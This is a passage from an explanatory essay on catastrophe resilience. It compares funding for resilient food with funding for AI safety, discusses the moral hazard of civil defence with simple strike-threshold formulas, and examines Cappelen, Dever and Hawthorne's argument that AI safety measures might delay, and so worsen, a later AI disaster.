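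Rivalry can block prevention even when everyone knows the cause of the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe dangers that persist because each party gains from an activity while others share the harm, and wars that happen although both sides would prefer a settlement. If ten countries run equally dangerous programmes, a country that stops its own removes about a tenth of the danger, but it can store food for all its citizens without the agreement of the other nine.

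The case for resilience is also strong when a measure is cheap and protects against many dangers. Emergency food may be the best example, and researchers have compared it directly with work on AI safety.

### Emergency food compared with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would preserve if spent on resilient foods or on AI safety. All four researchers had worked on emergency food, and two had also published on AI safety. They gave each uncertain input a range, drew values at random 32,000 times and compared the results. One version of the model used Denkenberger's estimates and a survey of researchers, and the other used Sandberg's estimates.

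| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost after the war | 42% | 7% |
| Long-term potential lost after the shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that preparation averts | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
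| Time the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |

The AI inputs were the same in both versions. On average, they imply that AI threatens roughly 5% of humanity's potential and that doubling the work of 500 safety researchers would avert 3% of this loss. Hiring one more researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, because newcomers attract others. Each hire therefore averts about 0.02% of the loss.

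The probability that the next dollar was better spent on emergency food than on AI safety was 98% in the survey version of the model and 99% in Sandberg's. For the hundred-millionth dollar, it was 84% and 93%. But these figures compare food with AI safety spending beyond an expected $3 billion, while emergency food had received less than $1 million. The model assumes that every doubling of the money spent on food adds the same benefit, so early dollars do far more good than later ones. Denkenberger and colleagues considered AI the more important danger but thought emergency food was more neglected. In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues concluded that AI safety should receive more money in total.

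The result depends heavily on judgement. Only 8 of 32 researchers answered the survey. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, which ran it, and two were authors of the paper. The two versions' estimates of the long-term harm from a 10% food shortfall differ more than 400-fold, and no data can show which is closer to the truth.

Denkenberger and colleagues varied only the food inputs. To make AI safety the better use of the next dollar, they had to set three of them to pessimistic values at once in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's. If AI threatened 25% of humanity's potential instead of 5%, and doubling the safety work averted 20% of the loss instead of 3%, money for AI safety would be worth over 30 times as much. It would still be worth less than the next dollar spent on food, but more than the hundred-millionth in both versions. An effect of 20% is above the model's range,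 but that range is also a guess.

Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. In *Evaluation 1*, Bates (2023) gave the lowest score and objected that a weak case for resilient foods could look strong beside an even weaker case for AI safety. Bates wanted a comparison with doing nothing, and found it absurd that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had wanted to attract money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety, and agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low.

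### Civil defence and moral hazard

Private refuges might make a few rich people care less about prevention, but protecting a whole country could make its leaders more willing to risk a war. Strategists argued about this throughout the Cold War. Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a country able to shelter and evacuate its people could resist threats, because its enemy would believe it was ready to fight. Critics feared that each side would see the other's shelters as preparation for a first strike. Some American analysts saw Soviet civil defence this way in the 1970s, but American intelligence officials judged in a 1978 assessment that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

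Different kinds of civil defence create different incentives. Let L₁ be the deaths a country expects if it strikes first, L₂ the deaths if its enemy does, and q the chance that the enemy will strike. A leader who wants only to minimize the country's own deaths strikes first if

L₁ < q · L₂

If L₁ is 60 million and L₂ is 100 million, the leader strikes when q exceeds 60%. Shelters near people's homes might cut both numbers by a quarter, which would leave the threshold at 60%. Evacuation mainly helps the side that chooses when the war starts. If it cuts L₁ to 20 million but L₂ only to 90 million, the threshold falls to 22%. Evacuation plans could therefore be more dangerous than permanent shelters, although either might make a leader bolder in a crisis.

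Protection can reduce the expected harm even if it makes war somewhat more likely. A measure that removes a share h of a catastrophe's harm still helps unless it multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 1/(1 − h) or more. If emergency food averted 30% of a war's harm, the chance of war would have to rise by about 43% to cancel the benefit.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the effect of moral hazard from what happened after scientists predicted nuclear winter. The expected death toll of a nuclear war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which might have cut the potential damage by 10%. From this they calculated that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of emergency food by about 1%, and they used averages of 4% and 0.4% in the two versions of their model. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one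 episode and the Soviet Union was also running out of money. It also concerns the size of arsenals, not how readily leaders would use them.

### Whether safety measures make a later AI failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safety measures might be harmful even if nobody becomes careless. They compare AI to a climber, just over a metre off the ground, who is bound to fall sooner or later. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher before falling and be hurt more badly. They argue that AI is also bound to cause a disaster, defined as at least 10,000 deaths, and that safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful and would do more harm. If the death toll from a failure starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, a ten-year delay raises it to about 10 million.

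This reasoning covers only the first disaster. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which an attacker plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If rescuers can save only the village, they should, even though the first attack to succeed would then be the deadlier one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could know the sequence of AI disasters in such detail.

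We can include later disasters by supposing that a small early one would kill d people and a large later one B. Without the safety measure, the small one happens, and there is a chance l that people learn enough from it to prevent the large one. With the measure, the small one does not happen, and there is a chance v that the measure prevents the large one too. The measure lowers expected deaths if

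v > l − d/B

When B is much larger than d, the case for the measure depends on whether it is more likely to prevent the large disaster than the lesson of a small one is. Wildavsky's confidence in trial and error suggests a high l, but people may repair a system after a modest accident and carry on as before. Some defenders of safety measures argue that a worse first failure would teach more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same problem would arise on every later climb and that institutions are slow to apply lessons. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe failure would end AI development for good.

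Others argue that disaster is not certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve that quickly, because the people and devices that carry out safety measures are never perfectly reliable, and preventing harm takes far more precision than causing it.

Another reply is that resilience measures such as backup power and food stores could keep a later failure from being so much worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs, but warn that limiting damage can also change when failures happen. If the death toll starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, a failure in year five kills 320,000 people. If failure is instead equally likely in year one or year nine, the average date is the same but the expected death toll is about 2.6 million. The warning fits AI monitoring tools better than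 food stores, because monitoring tools let a company keep running a more powerful system. Food stores affect when an AI fails only if they lead developers to take more risks.

A pause in AI development is the clearest exception to the argument in *AI Safety*. A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper overlooks this measure, which the commenter considers the main one that safety advocates want. A pause keeps AI from becoming more capable, so a failure during it would be no worse than one today. Cappelen and colleagues may not object, since they include bans on some AI research and limits on hardware among the policies their argument might support. But a pause works only if rivals also stop, and if it ends without better safety methods, development resumes from the same level of capability with no added protection.
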